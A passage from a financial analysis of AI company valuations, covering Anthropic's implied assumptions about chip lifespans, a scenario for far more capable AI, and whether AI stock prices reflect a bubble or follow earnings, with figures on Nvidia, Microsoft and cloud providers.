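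That is a severe case. Rival developers would face the same costs, so all of them might raise prices, and the replacement chips would do more work per dollar. Even so, anyone who buys Anthropic's shares implicitly assumes something about how long chips last.

The bet on far more capable AI is the least exposed to replacement costs. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that such systems bring Anthropic $5 trillion of revenue in 2036, at the same margin. By the method above, the company would be worth $10.3 trillion today if that revenue were certain, and a tenth of that is nearly half of its current market value. That much revenue would easily cover the bill for new chips, but a developer could still run out of money replacing chips before the breakthrough arrives.

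This reason also makes the price very hard to prove wrong. A bad quarter is weak evidence about whether the chance is one in ten, and reasonable people could put it at one in a hundred.

### A bubble, or prices that follow earnings

In a bubble, people buy mainly because they expect to sell to someone else for more, and prices no longer reflect any income the assets could plausibly produce. In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) think AI looks like a bubble. They accept that Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly and that it made an operating profit in the second quarter. But they point to the gap between what AI companies spend and what they earn, and to Anthropic's very large commitments to buy compute. They argue that investors will at some point lose patience and look for returns elsewhere.

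Damodaran has remarked that investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI rather than value them, meaning that they would apply a going multiple to annualised revenue without considering what profit it might lead to. The way Anthropic's shares trade supports this view. Anthropic sells for about 32 times annualised revenue, and OpenAI's reduced target valuation is 25 times.

Other evidence suggests that the market is not in the late stages of a mania. The large companies have real profits. Cloud revenue is growing fast at the three largest providers, and nearly half of AWS's extra sales have become operating profit. Investors also sell on disappointing news, which they seldom do late in a mania. Nvidia's shares were down 25% for the year by 4 December, according to Tangermann, and 36% over six months, though its scandals explain some of that. Growth of only 12% would be enough to justify Microsoft's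 share price.

Microsoft's share price, and probably Nvidia's too, seems better described as following earnings. This offers limited reassurance, because the spending on chips itself creates part of those earnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud company buys $100 of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia makes $60 of profit on the sale. Nvidia reports the $60 at once, while the buyer, using a six-year life, records a cost of only $16.67 in the first year. Together, the companies report about $43 of extra profit that year before any user has paid for anything. Over six years, the buyer records the full $100 cost, leaving the two companies $40 worse off together unless rent from users makes up the difference.

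While purchases grow quickly, early profits like Nvidia's outweigh the depreciation on older chips, and shares can look reasonably priced relative to those profits. If the hyperscalers halved their orders, Nvidia's profit would fall within months, but the buyers would keep recording depreciation on everything they had bought since 2021. An investor who pays 30 times Nvidia's profit therefore needs the replacement orders to arrive, which depends on the cloud companies earning enough from renting out chips to place them.
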